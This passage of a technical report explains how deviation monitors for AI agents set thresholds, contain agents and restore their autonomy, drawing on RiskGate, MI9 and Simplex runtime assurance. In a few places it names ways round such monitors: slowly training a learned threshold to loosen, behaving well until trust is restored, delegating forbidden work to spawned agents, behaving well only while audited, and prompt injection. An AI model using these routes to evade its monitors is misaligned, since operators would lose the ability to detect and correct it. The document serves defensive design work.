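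|---|---|
| 14 | about 8,300 |
| 20 | 170 |
| 28 | 75 |
| 60 | 39 |
| 100 | 33 |
| 500 | 27 |
| Known baseline | 26 |

If the operator used the limit of 26 with only 20 observations, about 60 percent of normal readings would raise an alarm. The correct limit of 170 solves that problem, but the monitor then misses most faults. It detects a shift of four standard deviations on one axis in only about 10 percent of readings, compared with 54 percent for a monitor with a known baseline.

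Amazon Web Services' *Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds, and warns that detectors with too little history produce false positives, which erode confidence in the whole system. Whether four weeks is long enough depends on how often the monitor takes a reading. Daily totals would give 28 observations and a limit of 75 for 12 axes, while hourly readings would give 672 observations. If neighbouring hours resemble each other, hourly readings help less than 672 independent observations would.

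The monitor cannot compute the Mahalanobis distance when it has fewer observations than axes, because the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. PRIMER-e describes a remedy called shrinkage, which averages the estimated matrix with a simpler one that has no correlations. This makes the distance more stable but the monitor less able to recognise odd combinations. If shrinkage halved the refund agent's correlation between calls and tokens from 0.8 to 0.4, case B's squared distance would fall from 40 to 13.3.

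A simpler solution is to monitor fewer axes at first. With three axes and 20 observations, the limit is about 18, so the monitor could already detect case B.

### Testing many axes

Separate limits on each axis avoid some of these problems, but every additional limit is another chance of a false alarm. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, gives the false-alarm rate for *k* independent axes, each with limits at three standard deviations:

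- rate = 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^*k*

For 12 axes this is 3.2 percent, or 46 false alarms a day with one check a minute.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the total at 1 percent with 12 axes, each axis gets a rate of 0.083 percent, which puts its limits at 3.34 standard deviations instead of 3. The correction works whether or not the axes are correlated, although it is stricter than necessary when they are. Šidák's correction allows slightly more per axis (0.084 percent) but assumes the axes are independent.

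Marín and Chaudhary apply the Bonferroni correction in RiskGate. They give each of its two KL divergences, one for transaction outcomes and one for tool calls, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, which keeps the total at or below 1 percent. The test for unequal treatment of customer groups has a separate total limit of 5 percent. Together, these could reach 6 percent, and Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that they do not control the rate across all detectors.

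These corrections account for several tests made at the same moment but not for repetition over time, so a monitor with a total false alarm rate of 1 percent per check still raises 14 false alarms a day.

### Run length and lasting faults

The average run length is the average number of readings until an alarm. Engineers want it to be long while the system behaves normally and short after a fault begins. If readings are independent and the alarm rate is constant, the average run length is one divided by that rate.

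A monitor that judges each reading separately needs a long time to detect a small lasting fault. If the refund agent started to make 4 extra tool calls on every task, which is one standard deviation, a single task would rarely look unusual. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) is better suited to such faults. For each new z-score, the monitor updates two sums:

- upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + *z* − *k*)
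- lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − *z* − *k*)

A two-sided CUSUM chart raises an alarm when either of its cumulative sums exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) reports that E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 and that it has optimality properties for detecting a shift of a given size.

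An exponentially weighted chart (EWMA) raises an alarm when a smoothed average of the readings moves too far from a fixed baseline. A larger weight λ on the newest reading makes it faster for large shifts and slower for small ones. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, gives average run lengths for each method:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single readings, limits at 3 | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
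|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fault) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM would detect the 4 extra tool calls after about 10 tasks instead of 44, with fewer false alarms. It is slower than single readings to detect a shift of three standard deviations because the sum takes time to build up, so engineers often combine it with limits on single readings. The EWMA chart in the table has the same false-alarm rate as single readings and detects every shift shown at least as fast.

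The advantage grows when false alarms have to be very rare. If the shop accepts one false alarm in 10,000 readings, limits on single readings would be at 3.89 standard deviations and would take about 520 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. By a standard approximation, CUSUM with *h* raised to about 8 would detect it in 16. Accumulating evidence therefore solves much of the base-rate problem for lasting faults, but not for a fault that lasts for only one action.

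The multivariate version of EWMA smooths all the z-scores and then uses the smoothed values to compute a Mahalanobis distance. *Multivariate Control Charts* simulates four measurements whose joint average shifts by a Mahalanobis distance of about 1. The chart raised an alarm after seven readings, but this was only one run. A limit on single readings with the same false-alarm rate would take about 59 readings on average.

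Starting both CUSUM sums at half the limit instead of zero also makes the test more sensitive just after a repair, when the fault may still be present. The average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation falls from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430. This suits an agent that has just regained its permissions.

### Calibrating on recorded behaviour

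For measures without a convenient formula, a monitor can find the threshold by simulation. Marín and Chaudhary draw 5,000 artificial samples from the baseline distribution, compute the KL divergence of each, and use the 99.5th percentile as the limit. Each sample needs to be the same size as the monitor's window. For three kinds of tool call, a window of 200 calls gives a limit of about 0.04 bits, and a window of 100 gives about twice that.

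This procedure treats the baseline as exact. If the baseline came from only 100 calls, its random error would typically make the divergence in a window of 200 calls three times as large as in the simulation. Without correction, the false-alarm rate would be about 17 percent instead of 0.5 percent. RiskGate smooths its baselines, which may reduce the error, but the paper does not measure by how much.

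Bootstrap calibration can account for this error. Narayanan and Nagaraj, who monitor an agent's written reasoning, draw a baseline and a recent window from approved examples, with replacement, and compute the distance between their averages. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the resulting distances to set the threshold for a false-alarm rate that the operator chooses. The default rate is 5 percent of windows for the riskiest agents, 1 percent for the middle group and 10 percent for the least risky. The paper does not explain why the middle group has the lowest rate.

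Conformal prediction provides a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution. The monitor collects scores from *n* normal runs, sorts them from lowest to highest, and chooses the threshold by position:

- threshold = the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 normal runs and α = 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If the new run is also normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the old and new scores. Five of those positions are above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

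The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. With 20 runs, as in some of the robot tests described earlier, the lowest is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. Guaranteeing a rate of one in 10,000 takes 9,999 runs. The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the actual rate for a particular threshold can be higher or lower. With 99 runs and an average of 5 percent, the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that assigned random scores would satisfy it while detecting almost nothing.

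The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. This condition fails when the agent changes. If the change is a fault, the monitor is supposed to raise an alarm. But if a harmless change, such as the shop's new fraud check, raised the average score by one standard deviation, a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms would produce them in 26 percent of runs, assuming normally distributed scores. If a change lowered the scores of fault-free runs instead, false alarms would become rarer and new faults harder to detect.

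Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that their bootstrap relies on the same assumption, which can fail when, for example, behaviour resembles the recent past. Marín and Chaudhary give a correction for such data in their test for unequal treatment. If neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5, 300 observations contain as much information as 100 independent ones. Recalibrating often on recent runs can restore roughly the right false-alarm rate after a harmless change, but it again allows slow drift to enter the baseline.

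### Warning and action levels

With a single threshold, the monitor responds the same way to a slightly unusual reading and an extreme one. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that a single threshold combines the decision to have a human review a reading with the decision to take the agent offline. They therefore set a separate shutdown level at 1.5 times the review threshold. AWS recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three.

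The cost calculation supports using two levels. Suppose a review costs the shop $5 but prevents only half of a $500 loss, because the agent keeps working until somebody looks. Shutting the agent down costs $100 and prevents the whole loss. A review is then worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 2 percent, and a shutdown is better than a review when the probability exceeds 38 percent. With the same scores and base rate as before, these probabilities correspond to thresholds of 3.33 and 4.18.

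| Response | Threshold | False alarms with one check a minute | Faults above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 3.33 | About four a week | 75% |
| Shutdown | 4.18 | One in about seven weeks | 43% |

The right distance between the levels depends on the drawbacks of each response, so neither a factor of 1.5 nor a step of one standard deviation suits every agent. A warning at two standard deviations would also be too sensitive for frequent checks. If only high readings count, checking once a minute would produce about 33 false warnings a day, while checking hourly would produce about one every two days.

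AWS also suggests limits based on ratios, such as three times the normal rate of tool calls or five times the average token use per session. For the refund agent, these limits would be 60 calls and 250,000 tokens, which correspond to z-scores of 10 and 20. Such limits can stop a runaway loop and don't require an estimate of the standard deviation, but they would miss all three of the agent's example cases.

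Another option is to require a deviation to persist, as the Agent Stability Index does by requiring three consecutive windows. This removes brief false alarms but adds a delay, and it would miss a single harmful action.

### Thresholds that learn

RiskGate does not keep its drift thresholds fixed. For each type of activity and customer tier, it has seven or eight candidate thresholds and treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. It selects the candidate with the highest value of

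- average reward + √2 × √(ln *N*/*n*)

where *n* is how often it has recently used that candidate and *N* is the total for all candidates. The second term encourages it to try options that it has used little. Each decision reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a factor of 0.999, so the learner effectively remembers about 1,000 decisions.

Marín and Chaudhary set these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
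|---|---|
| Correct block | +1.5 |
| Correct permission | +0.5 |
| Missed anomaly | −1 |
| Unnecessary block | −2 |

The paper says it is better to overestimate risk and accept some false positives, and that its rewards of −2 and −1 formalise this preference. But it assigns the −2 to false positives and calls an unnecessary block the most penalised outcome, which makes a learner more reluctant to block. It cites the same two rewards again to support its claim that, for suspicious bank transfers, missing fraud costs far more than blocking a legitimate payment.

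The best threshold depends on how much reward a wrong decision loses compared with the right one. If there is an anomaly, blocking earns 1.5 and permitting earns −1, a difference of 2.5. If there is none, permitting earns 0.5 and blocking earns −2, also a difference of 2.5. Since both errors lose the same amount, the best policy is to block when the probability of an anomaly exceeds 50 percent. The two penalties alone would give a more permissive threshold of 67 percent.

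Neither figure is cautious. With the scores and base rate used above, a cut-off of 50 percent corresponds to a threshold of 4.30 and detects 38 percent of faults, compared with 80 percent at the shop's best threshold. Swapping the two penalties would lower the cut-off only to 30 percent. Blocking at a probability of 1 percent would require a reward of about −246 for a missed anomaly, with the other rewards unchanged.

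One argument for penalising unnecessary blocks heavily is that they can harm people, such as the wrongly blocked applicants in the paper's credit example. RiskGate strengthens this penalty when block rates are unequal. This argument supports choosing rewards separately for each use, but not the paper's claim that the default rewards favour caution.

The learner may also favour too loose a threshold when faults are rare. If one decision in 10,000 involves a fault, a memory of 1,000 decisions contains none about 90 percent of the time. The memory then holds only correct permissions and unnecessary blocks, so the loosest threshold has the highest average reward.

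The learner would not settle on that threshold either, because its memory is so short. RiskGate rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1. When eight candidates are used equally, the term that encourages exploration is about 0.33. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 percent raises the average reward by only 0.006, so the learner would choose the better candidate only about 4 percent more often. The range of candidates would affect RiskGate's behaviour more than anything the learner found out about them.

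The rewards also depend on somebody finding out later whether each decision was right. Marín and Chaudhary expect this to take from hours to months. An anomaly that nobody discovers would probably count as a correct permission, so the learner could earn +0.5 for missing it.

If a threshold can loosen, an attacker might cause many odd but harmless actions, teach the learner that blocking is usually a mistake, and then attack. Marín and Chaudhary recognise this risk and allow RiskGate's automatic controller only to tighten thresholds, but the bandit can still select a looser candidate threshold. They consider this acceptable because the bandit learns slowly and from evidence, and because a separate check restores fixed, conservative thresholds if it becomes unstable. Slow, steady manipulation might not trigger that check.

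The shop could limit these risks by setting a maximum threshold based on its own costs and letting the learner choose only lower values. If this caused too many interruptions, a person could review recent false alarms and decide whether to raise the maximum.

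## What happens when the threshold is crossed

When the refund agent's score crosses the threshold, the shop can respond in several ways, listed here roughly in order of severity:

| Restriction | What changes for the refund agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | It works as before, but the monitor records every call in full | Prevents nothing by itself |
| Approval of each action | Staff confirm an action before it happens | Takes staff time |
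| Fewer permissions | It loses access to customer records, for example | Some legitimate tasks fail |
| Lower speed or spending | It may pay at most ten refunds an hour, up to $50 each | Harm continues, only more slowly |
| Handover | Staff or a simple script process the refunds | The fallback is slower or less capable |
| Stop | It does nothing | Customers wait, and some tasks stay half finished |

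Approval can take more work than a handover. An agent that makes 20 tool calls per refund and handles 100 refunds a day would need 2,000 approvals. At ten seconds each, that is about five and a half hours. Approving only the payments would take about 17 minutes, so approval should cover only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments.

The size of the score is a poor guide to which restriction to use. Case B has a squared distance of 40 and case C only 16, but B probably just wastes money, while C may be an attack. A limit on tool calls would deal with B. The shop should withdraw access to customer records in C. The monitor therefore has to report both the total score and which axes raised it.

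### Containment in stages

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause damage of its own. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that buys one position and is about to buy a second to offset the risk of the first. If the monitor stops the agent between the two trades, the firm is left exposed. MI9, their framework, therefore has four levels of containment:

1. The agent continues to work, but the system collects more data and asks a person to confirm high-risk decisions.
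2. The agent may finish its current task but may not make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. The agent loses certain tools, or gets safer versions of them, such as read-only access to a database.
4. The agent moves to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but simulated responses.

MI9 terminates an agent only when these levels fail to contain a critical violation. It also extends restrictions to other agents that the restricted agent has started, since the agent could otherwise delegate the forbidden work to them.

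The order of these levels does not suit every fault. Letting the agent finish its task is right for the half-completed trade, but it could be the worst response in case C, because the current task may be the attack.

The level of containment depends partly on the agent's risk tier. Wang and colleagues score agents from 0 to 3 on each of twelve criteria, such as how far ahead they plan and how much they remember, and agents with higher totals get stronger containment for the same violation. The criteria cover how capable and independent an agent is but not how much damage its tools could do, so a refund agent with a fixed routine and no memory could land in the lowest tier even though it pays out money. A company that uses the index should account for payment access separately.

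In the synthetic test described earlier, MI9 blocked only 58 percent of attempted violations as they happened, while two combinations of existing monitoring tools blocked 12 percent and 2 percent. No containment step acted on a working agent, so the results cannot show whether staged containment leaves fewer trades unhedged than simply stopping the agent.

### Runtime assurance and Auto GCAS

For decades, engineers who build aircraft and robots have studied the handover to a simpler controller. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a controller that nobody has proved safe and overrides it when necessary.

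*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned about the altitude, then ordered the pilot to pull up. The instructor, flying nearby, called "recover" over the radio at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected an imminent collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

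Assuming the average rate of descent, the three radio calls took at most about four seconds. Neither the warnings nor any fallback that needed the pilot's consent could help an unconscious pilot. Here the untrusted controller was a human and the trusted one was software, but the arrangement works the same way when both are software.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers safely on critical systems. It has three components and a rule that connects them:

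- a high-performance controller that normally runs the system and that nobody has to trust
- a simpler safe controller, which is the fallback
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in control
- a switching rule, by which the monitor hands over control while the safe controller can still keep the system within its safety limits

The main advantage is that only the monitor and the fallback need a proof of safety. Civil aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" when its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly a billion hours, so testing alone cannot establish such a rate for a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change the main controller. However, each update may invalidate a baseline of past behaviour.

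The monitor and the fallback must also keep working whatever goes wrong with the main controller. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run a neural network and the safety functions in two isolated environments on one chip. If the network gives a dangerous command or responds too late, the safe controller takes over. They tested this on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the network. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a fallback script that does not call the agent's language model.

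*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the complete design.

### Switching early enough

A system can be within its safety limits but no longer able to avoid violating them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but braking cannot prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the safety limits now from the smaller set of states in which a controller can keep satisfying them indefinitely. The monitor has to switch while the system is still in the smaller set.

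For a delivery robot that brakes to a halt, the boundary is easy to calculate. If the robot moves at speed *v*, the monitor and brakes take a time *τ* to react, and the robot then slows down at a constant rate *a*, it needs

- stopping distance = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, needs 3 metres to stop. At half the speed it needs only 1 metre. Slowing a robot down at the first sign of trouble therefore leaves more time for a stronger response.

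The formula also shows how far the robot travels before a slow monitor reacts. If a score needs ten readings to reveal a moderate fault, at one reading a second, that distance is 20 metres. Such a score can detect declining performance on an open route but reacts too late to protect a pedestrian three metres ahead.

Switching too early also has a drawback, because the fallback usually does the job less well. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to avoid unnecessary switches by calculating more exactly where the fallback can recover. They do the computationally demanding calculations beforehand for many conditions, and the monitor selects the relevant results while the robot drives. It can also choose among several fallback controllers. In tests that included a physical robot,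 the monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each control cycle.

### Predicted violations and deviations

Auto GCAS reacts to a predicted collision, whether or not the flying is unusual. An aircraft in level flight towards a mountainside may have an ordinary speed, altitude and engine setting. A deviation monitor using only those three axes would raise no alarm, while a monitor that compares the predicted path with the terrain would.

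A switch based on prediction can also carry a proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, give one that works even if the fallback controller itself is unreliable. The monitor always holds a stored plan that would keep the system safe indefinitely. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and then keeps the system safe.
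3. The monitor checks the plan by simulation, or by calculating every state that the system could reach.
4. If the plan passes, the monitor carries out its first command and stores the rest.
5. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command of the old plan.

The system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor only replaces it with another safe plan, so by induction the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose. Mehmood and colleagues note that safety alone is trivial to guarantee, since a monitor could reject every new plan. So they also prove that the main controller keeps control throughout if all its commands are recoverable and the other two components work optimally. In one scenario, 15 F-16s had to cross a circle. Neural networks alone caused a collision, but with the monitor the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart.

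Similar proofs are possible for some limits on software agents. Suppose the shop allows $2,000 of refunds a day. Before each payment, the monitor adds the amount to the day's total and blocks the payment if the sum would exceed $2,000. As long as every payment goes through the monitor, the total never exceeds the limit, whatever has happened to the agent. The proof needs no baseline and no assumption about how scores are distributed.

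But somebody has to describe the hazard first, and nobody can write an equation that predicts when a planted sentence will make an agent seek another customer's records. Nesti and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with their rover, because equations of motion do not include every danger on the road. They used a safety envelope, which sets limits on things like speed and the distance to obstacles. A deviation score needs even less knowledge, only a description of normal behaviour, but it does not guarantee that crossing the threshold means danger or that staying below it means safety.

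The two approaches work well together because every proof depends on a model of the system. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. If an oily floor halves the delivery robot's braking, it needs 5 metres to stop instead of 3, so a switch at 3 metres comes too late. Engineers can plan for the worst floor they expect, and they can also monitor the difference between commanded and actual braking and slow the robot down when it grows. This deviation shows that an assumption behind the proof no longer holds, which is more specific than showing that the robot is behaving unusually.

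### When stopping is dangerous

According to Mehmood and colleagues, a safe plan depends on the machine. A car can pull over and stop, and a drone can fly to the nearest emergency landing site. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so a group of them could fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes.

A trading agent is more like the aircraft than the car. Before each trade, a monitor could check that it has a tested plan for closing or hedging the resulting position. If an alarm came halfway through, the monitor would carry out that plan instead of just cutting the agent off. Stopping the refund agent is nearly harmless as long as no payment is left half recorded and somebody collects the waiting requests.

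A fallback can also stop working without anyone noticing. For example, a shop whose staff have not processed a refund by hand for a year cannot be sure that they still can. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a system that replaces an agent's reasoning on repeated tasks with fixed scripts and returns the work to the slower reasoning version if a script fails. Before a script takes over any work, the system checks that the reasoning version still runs with its model, instructions and tools. The reasoning version also handles every request that no script covers, so daily use tests it.

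### Restoring autonomy

If a monitor restricts and restores a system at the same level, a score near that level causes constant switching. In a physical system, this switching can cause instability even when each of the two controllers is stable on its own. Nesti and colleagues mention hysteresis as one remedy, which means setting a lower level for restoring than for restricting. Another is a minimum time between switches, which allows the disturbance from one switch to fade before the next.

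Suppose an agent's score normally averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a lasting fault has raised the average to 3. The monitor takes an independent reading every minute and restricts the agent whenever the score exceeds 3. The table shows how long a restriction lasts on average.

| Rule for restoring autonomy | Agent with the fault | Normal agent after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One reading below 3 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
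| One reading below 1 | 44 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Three readings in a row below 1 | 60 days | 4.3 minutes |

A normal agent loses about three more minutes under the strictest rule than under the loosest, and the strictest rule keeps the faulty agent restricted for two months. Real readings often resemble the ones just before them, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

Some designs avoid abrupt switches. A safety filter changes each command only as much as safety requires, although Jäger and colleagues report that such filters can flicker on and off near a limit. Blending takes a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and gradually shifts the weight towards the safe one. But averaging can produce a bad command even when both originals are good. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average can steer straight into it. Blending also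 makes little sense for most software agents, because actions such as sending an email can't be partly carried out.

### Measuring a restricted system

The table also assumes that a fault stays visible during the restriction, but the restriction often hides the fault by changing the behaviour that the monitor measures.

Suppose the shop responds to case C by removing the tool that reads customer records. The agent can no longer request records it should not see, so its refused requests fall from 6 to 0. Its calls and tokens are normal, so its squared distance is now 4, below the threshold of 11.3. The monitor could then restore the tool while the attacker's instructions are still in place, and the requests would start again.

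Conversely, a restricted agent could do its reduced job perfectly and never get its autonomy back. If it may only read the customer's message and draft a recommendation, it might make 4 tool calls and use 15,000 tokens. Its squared distance would then be about 16, even if refusals are normal.

A separate baseline for each restricted mode solves the second problem but not the first. To find out whether an agent would behave well with full permissions, the shop has to observe it attempting the full task. In Weber and Taneja's system, a new script first runs in "shadow", doing the work alongside the existing version while only the existing version's output takes effect. The refund agent could likewise propose refunds while staff make the real decisions, and it could receive simulated replies from any tool it has lost. If its proposals and tool calls look normal, the shop could restore access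 to records first, then small payments, and finally the full limit.

### Who may restore autonomy

AgentCap, the permission system described at the beginning, raises an agent's trust score automatically after normal outcomes. An agent under an attacker's control can exploit this by behaving well for long enough. Weber and Taneja's system can reduce an agent's autonomy without anyone's permission, but a person has to authorise each increase, and the agent never sets its own level. This takes little work when alarms are rare, but if a monitor raises many false alarms, somebody has to clear every one.

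In Marín and Chaudhary's RiskGate, the automatic controller can only tighten its limits, leave them unchanged or stop the agent. Loosening a limit would raise the safety score, which measures how much of the limit remains unused. If the divergence is 0.06 and the limit is 0.085, 29 percent remains. An attacker who got the system to double the limit would raise this to 65 percent without changing the agent's behaviour.

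Tightening the limit by a quarter, by contrast, leaves only 6 percent, again with unchanged behaviour. The lower score looks like a decline in RiskGate's forecast, which can lead it to tighten the limit again. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the forecast cannot distinguish real drift from the effect of tightening, and they accept the resulting pessimism as fail-safe. They also expect blocking more actions to bring the agent's behaviour back towards its baseline, but they have not tested this. If a blocked transaction counts as an outcome, more blocking could move the distribution of transaction outcomes further from the baseline.

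False alarms also accumulate under a tighten-only rule. In a simplified example, a monitor starts with the shop's best threshold of 3.15, checks a normal agent once a minute and lowers the threshold by a tenth after each alarm:

| False alarms so far | Threshold | Average wait for the next false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.15 | 20 hours |
| 1 | 2.84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 2.55 | 3 hours |
| 3 | 2.30 | 92 minutes |
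| 4 | 2.07 | 52 minutes |
| 5 | 1.86 | 32 minutes |

Each false alarm makes the next one come sooner, and the monitor reaches the last row after about 33 hours on average even when nothing is wrong with the agent. RiskGate's limits cannot fall below a set floor. If they would need to go lower and the agent is at the edge of its permitted range, RiskGate stops the agent. Marín and Chaudhary agree that only a person can fully correct excessive restriction, although the part of RiskGate that learns thresholds offers a slower way to correct it.

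The RiskGate paper justifies the rule on the grounds that a person can reverse an unnecessary block, but nobody can undo a data leak or a completed fraud. This argument is good for payments but weaker for a trading agent with an open position, or for a loan applicant who loses a house because of a wrongful block. The paper also proves that RiskGate always has an acceptable action available, but the proof counts a stopped agent as acceptable by definition. The paper calls this theorem deliberately weak, and it gives no assurance for systems that are dangerous to stop.

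A tighten-only rule is still reasonable where an attacker could influence the thresholds and stopping the system does little harm. It needs a scheduled review, perhaps weekly, in which a person compares the current limits with the original ones and resets them if the alarms were false.

### People as the fallback

Many of these designs rely on a person to take over, approve or restore. Ramesh and colleagues tested how people use a deviation score when they make the decision themselves. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot that could follow waypoints by itself or take commands from a joystick. They also continuously judged whether pairs of rotated shapes were the same. Each person did the task once with and once without a coloured bar showing the robot's health, which was calculated from the robot vitals described earlier. The bar was green above 0.7, amber from 0.7 to 0.5 and red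 below 0.5, with gradual transitions to prevent flickering.

| Average result | With health bar | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unhealthy time under manual control | 65% | 45% |
| Share of the run in which the robot was unhealthy | 62% | 78% |
| Completion time | 174 s | 175 s |
| Accuracy on the shapes | 90% | 95% |

Only the first and last differences were statistically significant. People took over more often when the robot was in trouble, but the bar also took attention away from their other task. Their self-reported workload hardly differed.

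This is weak evidence even for a pilot study. Ramesh and colleagues compared 13 measures, and 13 independent tests at the 5 percent level have about an even chance of producing at least one false positive. Each condition also had its own course, so some of the difference may come from the courses. One participant's comment is still useful for anyone who sets a warning level. The participant said red and green made it clear whether to take over, but found amber confusing because they didn't know what to do. A warning should come with an instruction, such as "check the last three refunds".

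Supervisors can fail when they have too little work as well as too much. The studies that Ramesh and colleagues review link overload to worse performance, and low workload to complacency and too much trust in the system. When real faults are rare, most alarms are false, and a person who approves a long series of harmless requests may stop reading them.

Weber and Taneja describe reliance on human authorisation as a bet that can be lost, so their system monitors the reviewers too. It records how long each decision takes, how often a reviewer rejects something and whether the reviewer opens the evidence. If approvals take seconds, nobody looks at the evidence and a quarter passes without a rejection, the system stops letting new scripts for that kind of task advance automatically. A low rejection rate may also mean there was nothing to reject. The shop could tell the difference by occasionally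 inserting a test request that a careful reviewer would refuse.

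## Why a low score does not show that behaviour is safe

Restrictions and fallbacks matter only after an alarm. Most of the time the refund agent's score stays below the threshold, and the shop will want to conclude that the agent is behaving well. That conclusion, and the scheme as a whole, depends on six premises:

1. Expected behaviour is acceptable.
2. Harmful behaviour departs from expected behaviour.
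3. The departure shows on at least one of the chosen axes.
4. The combined number preserves it.
5. The number crosses the threshold in time.
6. The restriction reduces the harm.

A low score is reassuring only if the first five premises hold, and a high score is useful only if the sixth does too. If each premise held in 90 percent of the cases that satisfied the ones before it, all six would hold in about 53 percent of cases (0.9⁶).

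Premise 3 fails in case D, where every refund goes to one account and no axis registers it. Premise 4 fails when good values on some axes offset a bad value on another. Premise 5 fails when the baseline shifts with slow drift in behaviour, or when a single action causes harm before the next reading. Premise 6 fails when stopping is dangerous, for example halfway through a hedged trade. Premises 1 and 2 concern the behaviour itself, before any axes are chosen.

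### Wrong from the first day

Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds on sale items, but the agent misread one sentence and has refused those refunds since launch. Sale items account for 5 percent of requests. The shop builds its baseline from the agent's first month, which includes the mistake. The agent uses an ordinary number of calls and tokens when it refuses these customers, so its z-scores stay near zero. A longer baseline would not expose the mistake, because it would only estimate the same wrong behaviour more precisely.

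If an agent was already making a mistake when its baseline was recorded, correcting the mistake could cause an alarm. For example, if the agent approved 80 percent of requests before the correction and approves 85 percent after it, the approval rate in a batch of 900 requests is now 3.75 standard deviations above the old average. A monitor that tracks the approval rate would not flag the mistake while it lasted, but would restrict the agent after it was corrected.

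A long record of low scores does not show that an agent is safe, because some faults may not affect the score. Suppose a shop thinks a new agent has a 10 percent chance of a lasting fault, and that half of such faults would leave the score unchanged. Months of low scores can rule out the other half, which lowers the chance of a fault to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 percent, where it stays however long the monitor runs.

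Somebody therefore has to compare the baseline with a standard that does not come from the agent. If a fault affects one task in 100, a person who checks 300 random tasks has a 95 percent chance of encountering it. For a fault that affects one task in 1,000, the same chance requires checking about 3,000 tasks. The person also has to recognise the fault, and may not do so if the policy's wording is ambiguous. An audit would also miss an agent that behaves well only while people are checking. In deceptive alignment, a system appears to share its developers' aims but pursues others. Marín and Chaudhary mention some forms of this among the failures that their framework may not cover.

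### The case for premise 2

There is a mathematical reason to expect harmful behaviour to differ from trusted behaviour. Call the probabilities with which a system chooses its actions its policy. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) relies on an earlier result that the KL divergence between two policies limits the difference in their expected costs. For a single decision whose cost lies between 0 and *C*, a standard inequality gives, with natural logarithms,

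- difference in expected cost ≤ *C* × √(KL/2)

If the worst possible action costs $500 and the divergence from a trusted policy is 0.02 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the expected cost per decision can differ from the trusted policy's by at most $50. This limit grows in proportion to the cost of the worst action, so a small divergence gives little assurance when that cost is very high, and none when costs have no upper bound. The limit also applies only if the reference policy is the trusted one.

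### When rare actions are very costly

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when there is no worst case. In RLHF, developers train a language model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model is trained on a limited number of human judgements and makes mistakes, so developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original language model, hoping to keep the new model in the region where the scores are reliable.

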